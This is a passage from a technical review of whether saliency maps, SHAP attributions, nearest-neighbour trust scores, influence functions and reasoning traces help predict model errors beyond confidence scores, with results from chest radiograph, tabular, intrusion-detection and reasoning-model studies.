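| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

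Enrichment alone was clearly informative only for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where adding it did the most harm. The highest upper limit in the last column is 0.0104, so the data exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. This makes the result more useful than a typical null result, which may only mean that the study was too small. There was plenty of room to improve on confidence, since the margin's AUROC never exceeded 0.69 for flagged findings.

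Grad-CAM works less well on transformers, and its maps for the transformer were close to uniform, so the team also computed LIME and SHAP attributions on up to 500 radiographs per site. For the transformer, the AUROC of LIME and SHAP enrichment stayed between 0.470 and 0.544, so a poor choice of attribution method doesn't seem to explain the result.

### The map and the score come from the same numbers

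For some convolutional networks, a saliency map might be expected to add nothing, because it is a rearrangement of the class score. DenseNet-121 is one of them. For these radiographs, its last internal layer was a grid of N = 100 positions, with 1,024 numbers at each. Let Aₖ(u) be the k-th number at position u, and let āₖ be its average over the grid. The network's raw score for a finding is

s = b + Σₖ wₖāₖ

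where the weights wₖ and the constant b (the bias) come from training. A class activation map applies the same weights at each position, before any averaging:

M(u) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u)

The sum of Aₖ(u) over the grid is Nāₖ, so adding up the whole map gives

Σᵤ M(u) = Σₖ wₖNāₖ = N(s − b)

The map's values therefore sum to N × (score − bias), where N is the number of positions. Grad-CAM weights each channel k by how strongly the score responds to it. In this network that response is wₖ/N at every position, so Grad-CAM produces the class activation map divided by N, with negative values set to zero.

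The identity fixes only the sum of a map's values, so maps with the same score can arrange those values differently. Suppose a grid has four positions, with the chest in the left half. A map with 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere has the same sum, and so the same score, as a map with 1 everywhere, but their enrichment is 2 and 1. Grad-CAM also drops negative values, so the visible maps can differ in total brightness even when the scores are equal. A map with the values 6, −2, 0 and 0 also adds up to 4, but its visible part adds up to 6.

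Location could have added information to the confidence score, because the rank correlation between enrichment and the margin was at most 0.15 in absolute value for flagged findings. Enrichment failed to predict errors because the location of the evidence had little to do with whether the flag was right. A confident false alarm arises when something in the image looks like the finding, and this lookalike is usually in the chest, as a true finding is.

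Other signals fail because they overlap too much with confidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) analysed error detectors based on an image classifier's internal features. Detectors that measure how clearly the classes separate lost their value when combined with the top probability, which already reflects that separation. A candidate signal is therefore more promising if it correlates weakly with confidence, but it must also be related to errors.

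### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. Enrichment had a standardized weight of −0.071 in the error predictor fitted to the NIH data, but +0.348 when the team refitted the predictor on the Hanoi data. LIME and SHAP showed a similar change for the convolutional network, so the reversal is not limited to Grad-CAM. The AUROC of enrichment rose from 0.496 at the NIH hospital to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

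Much of it probably reflects the mix of findings at each hospital, because pooling findings with different error rates can even reverse a relation. Suppose a network flags only enlarged hearts, always with an enrichment of 1.9, and hazy patches in the lungs, always with 1.4. It flags 100 of each at each of two hospitals. At the first, 30 heart flags and 40 lung flags are right, and at the second, 70 and 20 are right. Enrichment then has an AUROC of 0.45 at the first hospital and 0.75 at the second, even though it can't separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding.

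The real data look much like this. For the convolutional network, 20 combinations of finding and site had enough right and wrong flags to analyse. Enrichment predicted errors better than chance in three of them, and the margin in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 combinations, and the margin in 18. But the mix of findings may not be the whole explanation. The NIH labels came from the text of reports and contain mistakes, so some "wrong" flags there are probably true findings with sensible maps. Nearly two in five NIH test radiographs were also taken from front to back, while all the Hanoi ones were taken from back to front.

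Because of this reversal, testing a map-based filter at one hospital may not show whether it would help at another. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH hospital, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%.

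### Missed findings

The networks also missed findings that were present. For the convolutional network, maps were more concentrated for these missed findings than for correct negatives. The AUROC of enrichment was 0.351 at the NIH hospital, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values this far below 0.5 are informative because a user can reverse the score. Often, the image contains real evidence of the missed finding, but the network's output falls just short of the threshold.

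The margin measures near misses more directly, and its AUROC for the convolutional network's missed findings ranged from 0.697 to 0.842. Adding enrichment to the predictor fitted at the NIH hospital therefore helped little, with gains of at most 0.0018 for the convolutional network and 0.0076 for the transformer.

Enrichment produced larger gains when the team refitted the error predictors on labelled cases from each site. At Stanford, it raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network (interval 0.020 to 0.041) and by 0.052 for the transformer (0.028 to 0.078). In Hanoi, it added 0.024 for the convolutional network (0.018 to 0.029). These are the study's best results for saliency maps, and their intervals are well above zero. But the team added this analysis after the planned one and describes it as exploratory.

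The mix of findings may be responsible here too, because neither error predictor had the type of finding as an input. With thresholds set at the NIH hospital, the transformer missed edema (fluid in the lungs) in all 121 Stanford radiographs that showed it, nearly a quarter of its 500 missed findings there. If maps for edema have a typical level of enrichment, an error predictor with local labels could learn to predict errors from that level, when knowing that the finding was edema would be enough. Adding the type of finding to both predictors would show whether this is the cause.

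Even if the gains are real, a hospital would need its own labelled cases to obtain them. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that resetting the thresholds would be a better use of those cases. At Stanford, the networks still ranked radiographs with edema above those without it fairly well (AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76), so a lower threshold would have found many of the missed cases.

### What one summary of a map can miss

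The study's main limitation is that it reduced every map to a single number. Enrichment treats the whole chest as one region, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the right spot. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1, so few maps were misplaced badly enough for this measure to detect.

The maps varied a good deal within the chest. Radiologists had outlined 520 findings on the Stanford radiographs, and the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them. Other radiologists who marked the most representative point by hand hit the outline 88.8% of the time. Nobody has such outlines for a new patient, but an error predictor could check whether the map for an enlarged heart falls on the heart. Enrichment doesn't measure this, so the null result doesn't apply to it.

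Disagreement between attribution methods might also predict errors, but the team did not test this. For the convolutional network, the enrichment of LIME maps had a rank correlation of only 0.063 to 0.454 with that of Grad-CAM and SHAP maps. The error predictors were logistic regressions that gave enrichment the same weight for every finding. Letting the weight vary by finding might make better use of the maps, but it would require more labelled errors than some findings have. Stanford, for example, had only ten radiographs with a lung lesion.

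Ademola and Bodhani (2026) combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which chest radiographs to leave to a human. They used a single dataset, so they could not test whether the relation between explanations and errors changes between hospitals. According to Chapagai and colleagues, they reported only marginal gains.

### Attributions for tables

Every row of a table has the same columns, so an error predictor can use the attributions directly, without first adding them up by image region or kind of word. For models made of decision trees, SHAP values can also be exact, whereas text and images require random sampling. *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that rows with similar SHAP values often form groups that share a type of failure. Such groups might explain part of the grouping loss, but finding them doesn't show that confidence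 would miss their errors.

Controlling for the original input is especially important with tables. In a linear model with independent columns, a column's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If income has a weight of 0.02 and a customer earns 10 units more than average, the SHAP value for income is 0.2. An error predictor that already has the income column can compute this by rescaling, so SHAP values add no information. In a tree model, a column's effect can depend on the other columns, and SHAP values may save a small error predictor from having to learn those combinations.

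Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, provide the closest thing to a nested test. Their system classifies packets of internet traffic as harmless or as one of several attacks. A neural network compresses each packet into 12 numbers, and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, assigns the class. They then trained three error predictors. All three received the 12 numbers, and each also received something different:

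- The first received the sorted class probabilities and the gap between the top two.
- The second received the SHAP values for the predicted class.
- The third received the sorted probabilities and a measure of how much each of the 12 numbers helps XGBoost overall.

The third predictor's importance measure is the same for every packet, so it cannot contain information about individual errors. This makes that predictor a useful control, although the team did not present it as one. Any difference between it and the predictor with probabilities must come from chance or the details of fitting.

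| Signal | AUROC, CIC-IDS-2017 | Errors caught | AUROC, ACI-IoT-2023 | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap between the top two probabilities | 0.895 | 40.1% | 0.911 | 52.9% |
| Predictor with probabilities | 0.923 | 50.9% | 0.924 | 55.9% |
| Predictor with SHAP values | 0.925 | 53.6% | 0.924 | 55.9% |
| Predictor with probabilities and constant values | 0.923 | 51.6% | 0.926 | 58.8% |

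The caught-error columns show the share of errors each signal detects when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of correct predictions. CIC-IDS-2017 contains ordinary network traffic, and ACI-IoT-2023 contains traffic from connected devices such as cameras.

Compared with raw confidence, SHAP values appear to raise the AUROC by 0.030 on the first dataset. Nearly all of that gain comes from training an error predictor rather than from the SHAP values, since the version with probabilities gains 0.028. The remaining 0.002 is no larger than the advantage of the constant values on the second dataset. The percentages of errors caught on that dataset correspond to 18, 19 and 20 out of 34, so the constant values may have caught only one extra error.

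The SHAP values replaced the probabilities rather than being added to them, so this was not a strict test of what SHAP adds. SHAP values sum to the model's score for the predicted class minus a fixed baseline, so the predictor could still recover part of the confidence score from them. Tran and colleagues would have needed a fourth predictor that used both to test whether SHAP values contain information that the probabilities lack.

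SHAP values did better on kinds of attack that were absent from training. The classifier necessarily mislabels these packets, and the task was to tell them apart from familiar traffic. The AUROC was 0.745 with SHAP values and 0.728 with probabilities on the first dataset, and 0.938 and 0.921 on the second. The constant values changed these figures by at most 0.003, so the advantage of 0.017 on each dataset looks less like noise, although the results have no confidence intervals. The advantage also fits the larger grouping losses that Perez-Lebel and colleagues found on unfamiliar images.

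The advantage would be more useful on one dataset than on the other. At the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar traffic, the predictor with SHAP values caught 59.0% of the new attacks on connected devices, and the predictor with probabilities caught 48.9%. On the other dataset, each predictor caught only 14.5%, while using the raw gap between the top two probabilities caught 21.2%.

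## Do similar training examples reveal errors that confidence misses?

Researchers had to reduce word attributions and saliency maps to a few numbers before an error predictor could use them, but explanations by example need less conversion. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia on a radiograph, and two of the three most similar training radiographs came from healthy patients. A doctor who sees those images has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, and a program can detect the same disagreement by counting the labels. The neighbours therefore work as both an explanation and a reliability score. They can also distinguish an input that resembles examples of two different classes from one that resembles nothing in the training data, even though confidence may be equally low for both.

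### The trust score

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues divides the distance from an input to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. Before measuring, the method discards the fraction α of each class's training examples that lie in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers. The distance to a class is then the distance to its closest remaining example.

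Suppose a blood test gave values of 1, 2, 3 and 7.5 for the healthy patients in the training data, and 8, 9, 10 and 11 for the ill ones. The classifier predicts "healthy" for a new patient with a value of 7. Without the filter, the nearest healthy patient is 0.5 away and the nearest ill one is 1 away, so the trust score is 1/0.5 = 2, which supports the prediction. But the healthy patient at 7.5 is far from the other healthy patients and may have the wrong label. With α = 0.25, the filter removes that patient. The nearest healthy patient is then 4 away, and the trust score falls to 1/4 = 0.25. If the classifier had predicted "ill", the score would be 4/1 = 4.

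Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, a sufficiently low trust score means the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for the input. A sufficiently high score means the two agree. The proof assumes that each class occupies a well-behaved region of the data space, apart from some scattered noise. It also assumes that if an input is closer to one class's region than to another's by some margin, the closer class is more probable. With a margin of 20% and unlimited data, the guarantee would cover only scores below 0.8 or above 1.25.

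A prediction can match that of the best possible classifier and still be wrong. If 55% of patients with a certain test result are ill, the best possible classifier predicts "ill" for all of them and is wrong 45% of the time. According to the paper, the theorem therefore identifies unreasonable decisions rather than errors.

The guarantee also needs many more training examples when the data vary in many directions. The paper's bound on the error in locating each class's region shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions in which the data mainly vary. Halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many examples when d is 2, and about a million times as many when d is 10.

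In experiments by Jiang and colleagues on five tabular datasets, the trust score identified right and wrong predictions more precisely than the classifier's confidence, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or a logistic regression. On images of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, it brought little or no improvement. They call the result on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, "essentially a negative result". Measuring distances in different layers of the network made little difference.

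### Neighbours as a second opinion

A trust score below 1 means that the nearest remaining training example belongs to a different class from the one the classifier chose. The score in effect compares the classifier's prediction with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example. Its usefulness depends on how accurate the second classifier is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

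Suppose a task has two classes and the two classifiers make their errors independently. If the main classifier is right 80% of the time and the neighbours are right 95% of the time, they disagree on 23% of inputs, and the main classifier is wrong in 83% of those disagreements. If the accuracies are swapped, they still disagree on 23% of inputs, but the main classifier is wrong in only 17% of them. That is still well above its overall error rate of 5%, so disagreement is somewhat useful for predicting errors. In the first case, though, the obvious remedy is to use the neighbours' answer instead of flagging the main classifier's.

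This may explain why the trust score's advantage shrank when Jiang and colleagues trained a digit-reading network to higher accuracy. They infer that the trust score adds less information to confidence when the network is more accurate. But they compared the two scores separately, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the trust score adds to confidence.

Neighbours found using a network's own features are a less independent check on its mistakes. The final layer computes the answer from the features just before it, so inputs with similar features get similar answers. If the network gives a healthy patient's radiograph features similar to those of pneumonia cases, the nearest neighbours will be pneumonia cases and will appear to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

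### Neighbours at every layer

One way round this problem is to look for neighbours earlier in the network, before the mistake has happened. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, reason that when a network misclassifies an image, some layer must have moved it away from examples of the right class and towards examples of the wrong one. Their method searches every layer for the 75 training examples whose internal features are most similar to those of the new input. For each candidate label j, it counts the neighbours that have a different label:

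α(x, j) = the number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose label is not j

The method then compares this count with the counts for several hundred held-out examples, computed using their true labels. The support for label j is the share of held-out examples with a count at least as high. The method predicts the label with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's "credibility".

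Suppose the network has four layers, so each input has 300 neighbours. If 30 of them disagree with the best label, and 600 of the 750 held-out examples have at least 30 disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 600/750, or 80%. If 270 disagree, and only 15 held-out examples have at least that many, the credibility is 15/750, or 2%.

Credibility measures how unusual the disagreement among the neighbours is, not the chance that a prediction is right. Up to about 10% of ordinary inputs will therefore have a credibility below 10%, even if the classifier almost never errs. Papernot and McDaniel found that the network's own probabilities looked better calibrated on ordinary test images. Credibility did better on unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated images and objects from classes absent from training, where it was below 10% while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

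Lower scores on unfamiliar inputs are a useful warning, but they are weak evidence that the scores can identify errors on ordinary inputs. A network is always wrong about a class it has never seen, so catching those errors requires only detecting that the input is unusual, which is a different task from finding the misread digits among ordinary ones.

### Confidence and neighbours together

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on what similar training examples add to confidence scores. Its method, NeighborAgg, finds the training examples nearest to the input in every class and converts each distance into a similarity. A small neural network takes these similarities and the classifier's probabilities for all classes, and learns from separate labelled data to predict the true class. The reliability score is the probability this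 network gives to the original classifier's answer.

The table shows AUROCs for predicting errors on three tabular datasets, used for recognising letters, identifying land cover from satellite data, and predicting credit card defaults.

| Data and original classifier | Top probability | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters, random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
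| Letters, neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Land cover, logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Land cover, random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Land cover, neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Card default, logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Card default, random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| Card default, neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

NeighborAgg beat the other two scores in every row. Its gain over confidence was by far the largest for logistic regression on letters. Logistic regression can only draw straight boundaries between classes, which suits letters badly, and classifying by neighbours probably works much better. For card default, where the neighbours alone did poorly, the gains for the two stronger classifiers were under 0.01.

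These gains overstate the neighbours' contribution, because the top probability had no extra training. For the neural network on letters, temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.938, nearly three quarters of NeighborAgg's gain. With more than two classes, rescaling can change how examples rank by top probability, because each top probability depends on the scores of all the classes.

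Rescaling can also fix rounding errors. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded a vision transformer's top probability to exactly 1 for 82% of test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects. Those images all tied on confidence. Using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 without adding any information. A neighbour score could seem to improve on confidence by as much merely by breaking the ties.

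The proper nested comparison is between NeighborAgg and a version of the same network that receives only the class probabilities. Xiong and colleagues tested both on seven tabular datasets, along with a version that receives only the neighbours. They report that the full version beat the other two on all seven, but in an appendix covering every classifier and measure they write "almost all". Most of these results appear as bars, but the paper gives figures for two of the larger gains, 8.83% for diagnosing faults in electric motors and 3% for predicting which bank customers will accept an offer. It does not specify which measure or original classifier these percentages refer to.

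This is better evidence than most studies of attributions provide, because the baseline had all the probabilities and the same training. It shows that neighbours can add information to confidence on tabular data. But the experiment has no control that receives the original columns instead of the neighbours. Such a control would also act as a second classifier and might find the same errors without any similar examples. The repeated runs used different random seeds but the same data split, so they don't show how much the gains would vary with new test cases.

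The results for images were mixed. On handwritten digits, NeighborAgg and the trust score both reached an AUROC of 0.964, against 0.905 for the top probability. On CIFAR-10, NeighborAgg reached 0.875, the trust score 0.870 and the top probability 0.837. On pictures of clothing, all three scored between 0.913 and 0.915. The gains on digits and CIFAR-10 are larger than those Jiang and colleagues found on the same datasets, but the two teams used different networks and prepared the features differently. As with tables, a gain over the raw top probability may come partly from the extra training.

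### Larger benchmarks

Broader comparisons have found less benefit from alternatives to confidence. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine scores on six kinds of medical image, from tissue slides to photographs of the retina. Their baseline was the softmax probability of the predicted class (softmax converts a network's raw outputs into probabilities). No other score consistently beat it, including those that need several trained networks. The result was the same when they tested most of the scores on two other network designs.

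The trust score did well on four of the six datasets, but it was clearly worse than softmax at detecting errors in images of kidney cells and in chest radiographs that might show pneumonia. Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the networks' features and saw that the classes overlapped more in these two datasets than in the others. If a new image has close neighbours from several classes, the two distances in the trust score are nearly equal, and small differences in position determine which is larger. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only six datasets and a visual judgement of overlap.

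Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, a measure related to the trust score, but not the trust score itself. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the typical features of each class, adjusted for how widely the features spread. With a vision transformer, it had a worse risk-coverage curve than softmax on all six ordinary test sets. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the area under the curve was 0.188, compared with 0.086 for softmax.

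The distance did better on some unfamiliar classes. When the team trained the transformer on only some of the digits in a set of house numbers and then added the missing digits to the test, the area was 0.124 for the distance and 0.147 for softmax (lower is better). Papernot and McDaniel found the same difference between unfamiliar and ordinary inputs.

Neither benchmark combined a neighbour score with confidence, so neither contradicts the nested result for tables. However, their results show that replacing confidence with a distance is unsafe, particularly if the features separate the classes poorly.

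### Overconfidence far from other examples

Neighbours can be informative even without their labels, because the distance to them shows whether an input is unusual. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether image classifiers are too confident about unusual inputs. For each ImageNet photograph, they measured the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. The neighbours came from held-out photographs, not the training set, so the distance measures how crowded the space around a photograph is and is not strictly an explanation by training example.

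The team matched photographs from the most crowded fifth of the data with photographs from the sparsest fifth that had similar confidence, then compared the network's accuracy on the two groups. The difference was statistically significant in over 80% of 504 public models, and in 72% after correcting for the number of tests. Most models were less accurate in the sparse regions than in the crowded ones at the same confidence. Temperature scaling made no noticeable difference.

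The paper's illustration resembles the strong and weak halves of the earlier worked example. A model reports 70% confidence on every input but is right 90% of the time in a crowded region and 50% of the time in an equally common sparse one. Knowing the region would reduce uncertainty about whether the model is wrong by 0.15 bits.

The real differences may be far smaller. Each matched group had about 20,000 predictions. At an accuracy near 80%, a gap of 0.8 percentage points would be significant, but two equally sized groups with that gap would have a grouping loss of only 0.000016. The finding is therefore compatible with the nearly zero grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated on ImageNet photographs. The test may also overstate significance, because each group must count some photographs more than once. A fifth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs is only 10,000.

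Memorisation may be one cause of the overconfidence. In sparse regions, accuracy was 31.7 percentage points higher on training photographs than on new ones, compared with 0.6 points in crowded regions. A network that has memorised its few unusual examples may be just as confident about new ones that it hasn't learned to recognise.

To correct the bias, the team estimated the chance that a prediction was right from its confidence and proximity together. They then measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions with similar confidence and proximity. On photographs of plant and animal species, many of them rare, temperature scaling left a gap of 2.34 percentage points, and adding proximity reduced it to 1.43. For a language model that sorts questions by topic, the gap fell from 2.22 to 1.34. Adding proximity did not always reduce the gap, which rose slightly from 2.46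 to 2.61 after isotonic regression on a test of textual inference.

This method has the right inputs for measuring improvement over confidence alone, but all four measures in the experiments assess calibration, not how well the method ranks errors.

### Influential training examples

A similar training example may have had little effect on the model, and an influential one may not look similar. Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples that shaped a prediction. Influence functions, a common method, estimate how the loss on a test case would change if one training example had more weight:

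influence = −g*ᵀ C⁻¹ g

Here g and g* are the gradients of the loss on the training example and the test case, which measure how each loss changes with the model's parameters. C describes the curvature of the training loss. For a model with one parameter, gradients of 3 and 2 and a curvature of 6 give −1, so putting more weight on the training example would lower the loss on the test case.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to models that take both images and text. Its system, MOSAIC, divides a training example's influence among the model's internal features, then traces each feature to a region of the image or a phrase in the text. Yao, Yu and colleagues applied it to small Qwen and Gemma models that captioned photographs, classified findings on chest radiographs and answered questions about images.

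Yao and colleagues' evidence about errors comes from two answers to questions about images, one right and one wrong. For the right answer, the influential examples and features matched the relevant part of the image. For the wrong one, they concentrated on something visually prominent that fitted the mistaken answer. The comparison helps explain why the model failed, but Yao and colleagues did not test whether such patterns predict errors across many answers or compare the patterns with confidence scores.

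The two cases also suggest why predicting errors might be difficult. In both, the influential examples supported the model's answer. A person who doesn't know the right answer may find the support for a wrong one just as convincing. An error predictor would need a difference between right and wrong answers that can be seen without knowing which is right, such as influential examples that conflict with one another.

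In the same study, removing the image and recalculating the influences partly reversed the ranking of training examples, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.56 across the six combinations of model and task. If the ranking for a particular answer barely changed, the model might have been relying on the question alone. One could test whether such answers are wrong more often than others with the same confidence. But asking the model again without the image and checking whether its answer changes would take much less computation, so a fair test would include that as a control.

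## Does confidence still mean the same when a model reasons before answering?

The image and tabular classifiers produced a prediction and its probability in one step, and the explanation came afterwards. A reasoning model writes its trace first, and the probability of its final answer depends on the whole trace. The trace may help predict errors, but it also affects the confidence score that researchers compare it with.

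### How a trace settles the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the text so far. If the model's reasoning ends with "so the total is 12", it will almost certainly answer 12, even if the arithmetic is wrong. A high probability for that answer mostly shows that the answer matches the reasoning.

Suppose a model's traces on some question lead to 12 in 60% of cases and to 15 in the other 40%, and the final answer matches the trace 99% of the time. Let A be the answer and R the trace. The uncertainty about which answer the model will give then has two parts:

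H(A) = I(A; R) + H(A | R)

The total uncertainty, H(A), is about 0.97 bits. Writing the trace resolves 0.89 bits, leaving 0.08 at the answer itself. The answer's probability is then 0.99, whichever number the model gives. Sampling many traces would reveal the 60–40 split. A single trace might also give some sign of it if the model was visibly uncertain at the step where the two paths diverge.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*. In one of their examples, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) answers "3 inches" when the right answer is 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rises as its reasoning trace converges on that answer, and ends up higher than when the model answers without reasoning.

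In tests of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of image questions, reasoning usually improved accuracy, but scores based on the answer's token probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable. Asking the model whether its own answer was correct gave mixed results.

### The collapse of answer entropy

In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) measured how much information the answer's probabilities can lose. Four vision-language models answered the same 1,000 yes/no questions about whether a photograph contained a given object. Answer entropy is the average entropy of the model's token probabilities while it writes the answer, and trace entropy is the same average over the reasoning. The table gives each measure's AUROC for separating wrong "yes" answers from right ones.

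| Model | Wrong "yes" answers | Answer entropy | Trace entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 51 | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 |

For the reasoning version of Qwen, answer entropy predicted errors no better than chance. Trace entropy did better, but still far worse than answer entropy had done without reasoning. Reasoning does not always make answer entropy uninformative, since GLM also reasoned before nearly every answer and its answer entropy still helped predict errors. The fourth model, InternVL3, reasoned on only half the questions. On those, the two entropies performed almost equally, at 0.602 and 0.608, but there were only 17 wrong "yes" answers.

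The drop from 0.899 to 0.492 is much too large to be chance. The advantage of trace entropy is less certain. With 34 errors among about 435 answers, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a margin of roughly ±0.10 on each of Qwen's two AUROCs. Qwen's gap of 0.155 is barely larger than the margin on the difference if the two estimates are uncorrelated, and GLM's gap of 0.043 could easily be noise.

Singal looked at "yes" answers separately because the reasoning Qwen model was more confident in its "yes" answers than in its "no" answers, whether or not it was right. Across all the model's definite answers, answer entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.554 and trace entropy with 0.636.

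The collapse also depended on the questions. On HallusionBench, a harder set about illusions, charts and edited images, answer entropy scored 0.662 for the reasoning Qwen model and 0.627 for the non-reasoning one. Trace entropy scored higher, at 0.764. Singal reports 0.786 for trace entropy over both sets of questions combined, which is higher than the result on either set alone. The pooling problem described earlier probably explains this, because errors were more common and traces more uncertain on HallusionBench.

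For the object questions, it was better not to reason. The reasoning model gave no clear answer to 221 of the 1,000 questions. Excluding those, and the fifth of the remaining answers with the longest traces, left 627 answers with 93.8% accuracy, or about 39 errors. Filtering the non-reasoning model's answers by entropy left 630 with 96.7% accuracy, or about 21 errors.

Singal did not combine the two entropies in one error predictor. Each model answered each question only once, so the study could not compare the entropies with agreement across repeated answers. The two versions of Qwen also had different training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of writing a trace.

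### Reasoning on and off in the same weights

Althoubi removed that difference by using Qwen3 text models, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi counted each mode as a separate model, so two sizes of Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion parameters) gave four models. Two Olmo-3 models that reason and two Gemma-3 models that don't brought the total to eight. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers. Three benchmarks contained open-ended mathematics problems, and the other two, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, were multiple-choice.

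Althoubi trained an error predictor for each model on MATH-500, one of the mathematics benchmarks. Each predictor combined six signals: agreement among the eight answers, the log-probability of the answer, token entropy, trace length, a count of hedging words, and a probe of the model's internal activations. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so a more confident final answer counted as a sign of error when reasoning was on.

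The weight was negative for all four reasoning models and positive for three of the four others. Qwen3-32B was the exception, with a negative weight both with reasoning (−0.379) and without it (−0.080), so the 8B model is the only one whose weight changes sign between the two modes.

A negative weight means that among answers alike on the other five signals, the more confident ones tend to be wrong more often. This may not be true of confident answers overall, because a signal that is mildly useful alone can get a negative weight once agreement has accounted for its useful part. The weights support the idea that the answer's probability measures commitment, but they come from a single fit without confidence intervals, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

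Agreement remained a strong signal in both modes, although it was slightly weaker with reasoning on.

| Model and problems | AUROC of agreement, reasoning off | AUROC of agreement, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B, other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-32B, other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

One reason for the decline may be that reasoning makes a model repeat its mistakes, and wrong answers that agree can be mistaken for correct ones. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model's wrong answers to a problem are 5, 5, 5 and 7, three of the six possible pairs match, for a score of 0.5. On MATH-500, the average score for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.379 without reasoning to 0.509 with it. The score rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark,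 and in nine out of nine when Althoubi used only problems that both modes often got wrong.

Pooling may exaggerate the decline on the other four benchmarks. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 19% on the hardest of them to 76% on the easiest, so agreement could predict many errors just by reflecting which benchmark a problem came from. With reasoning, accuracy ranged only from 63% to 90%. Agreement predicted errors better without reasoning on just three of the five individual benchmarks.

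In this study, "entropy" refers to two very different signals. Entropy over the eight sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model. Entropy over the answer's tokens had an average AUROC between 0.453 and 0.621, and for Olmo-3-32B the AUROC ranged from 0.389 on MATH-500 to 0.803 on competition problems.

Token entropy was also weak for models that weren't in a reasoning mode, perhaps because they still wrote out their working. With reasoning off, the Qwen3 models used 1,405 tokens per answer on average, which is plenty to work out an answer before stating it. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with shorter worked solutions, not with immediate answers.

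Combining agreement with the other five signals gave no average advantage over agreement alone on the four benchmarks not used for fitting. The combination did better than agreement for three of the four reasoning models, but worse for all four non-reasoning models. Changes for the reasoning models ranged from −0.017 to +0.030, with a mean of about +0.014, and the average loss for the non-reasoning models was about the same size.

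This difference could be due to chance, because the gains for individual models have no confidence intervals, but it is consistent with the matching errors, which leave more for other signals to add. The trace may not explain the difference, though. For all four reasoning models, the probe of internal activations had the largest weight after agreement, ahead of every signal from the text.

### Uncertainty along the trace

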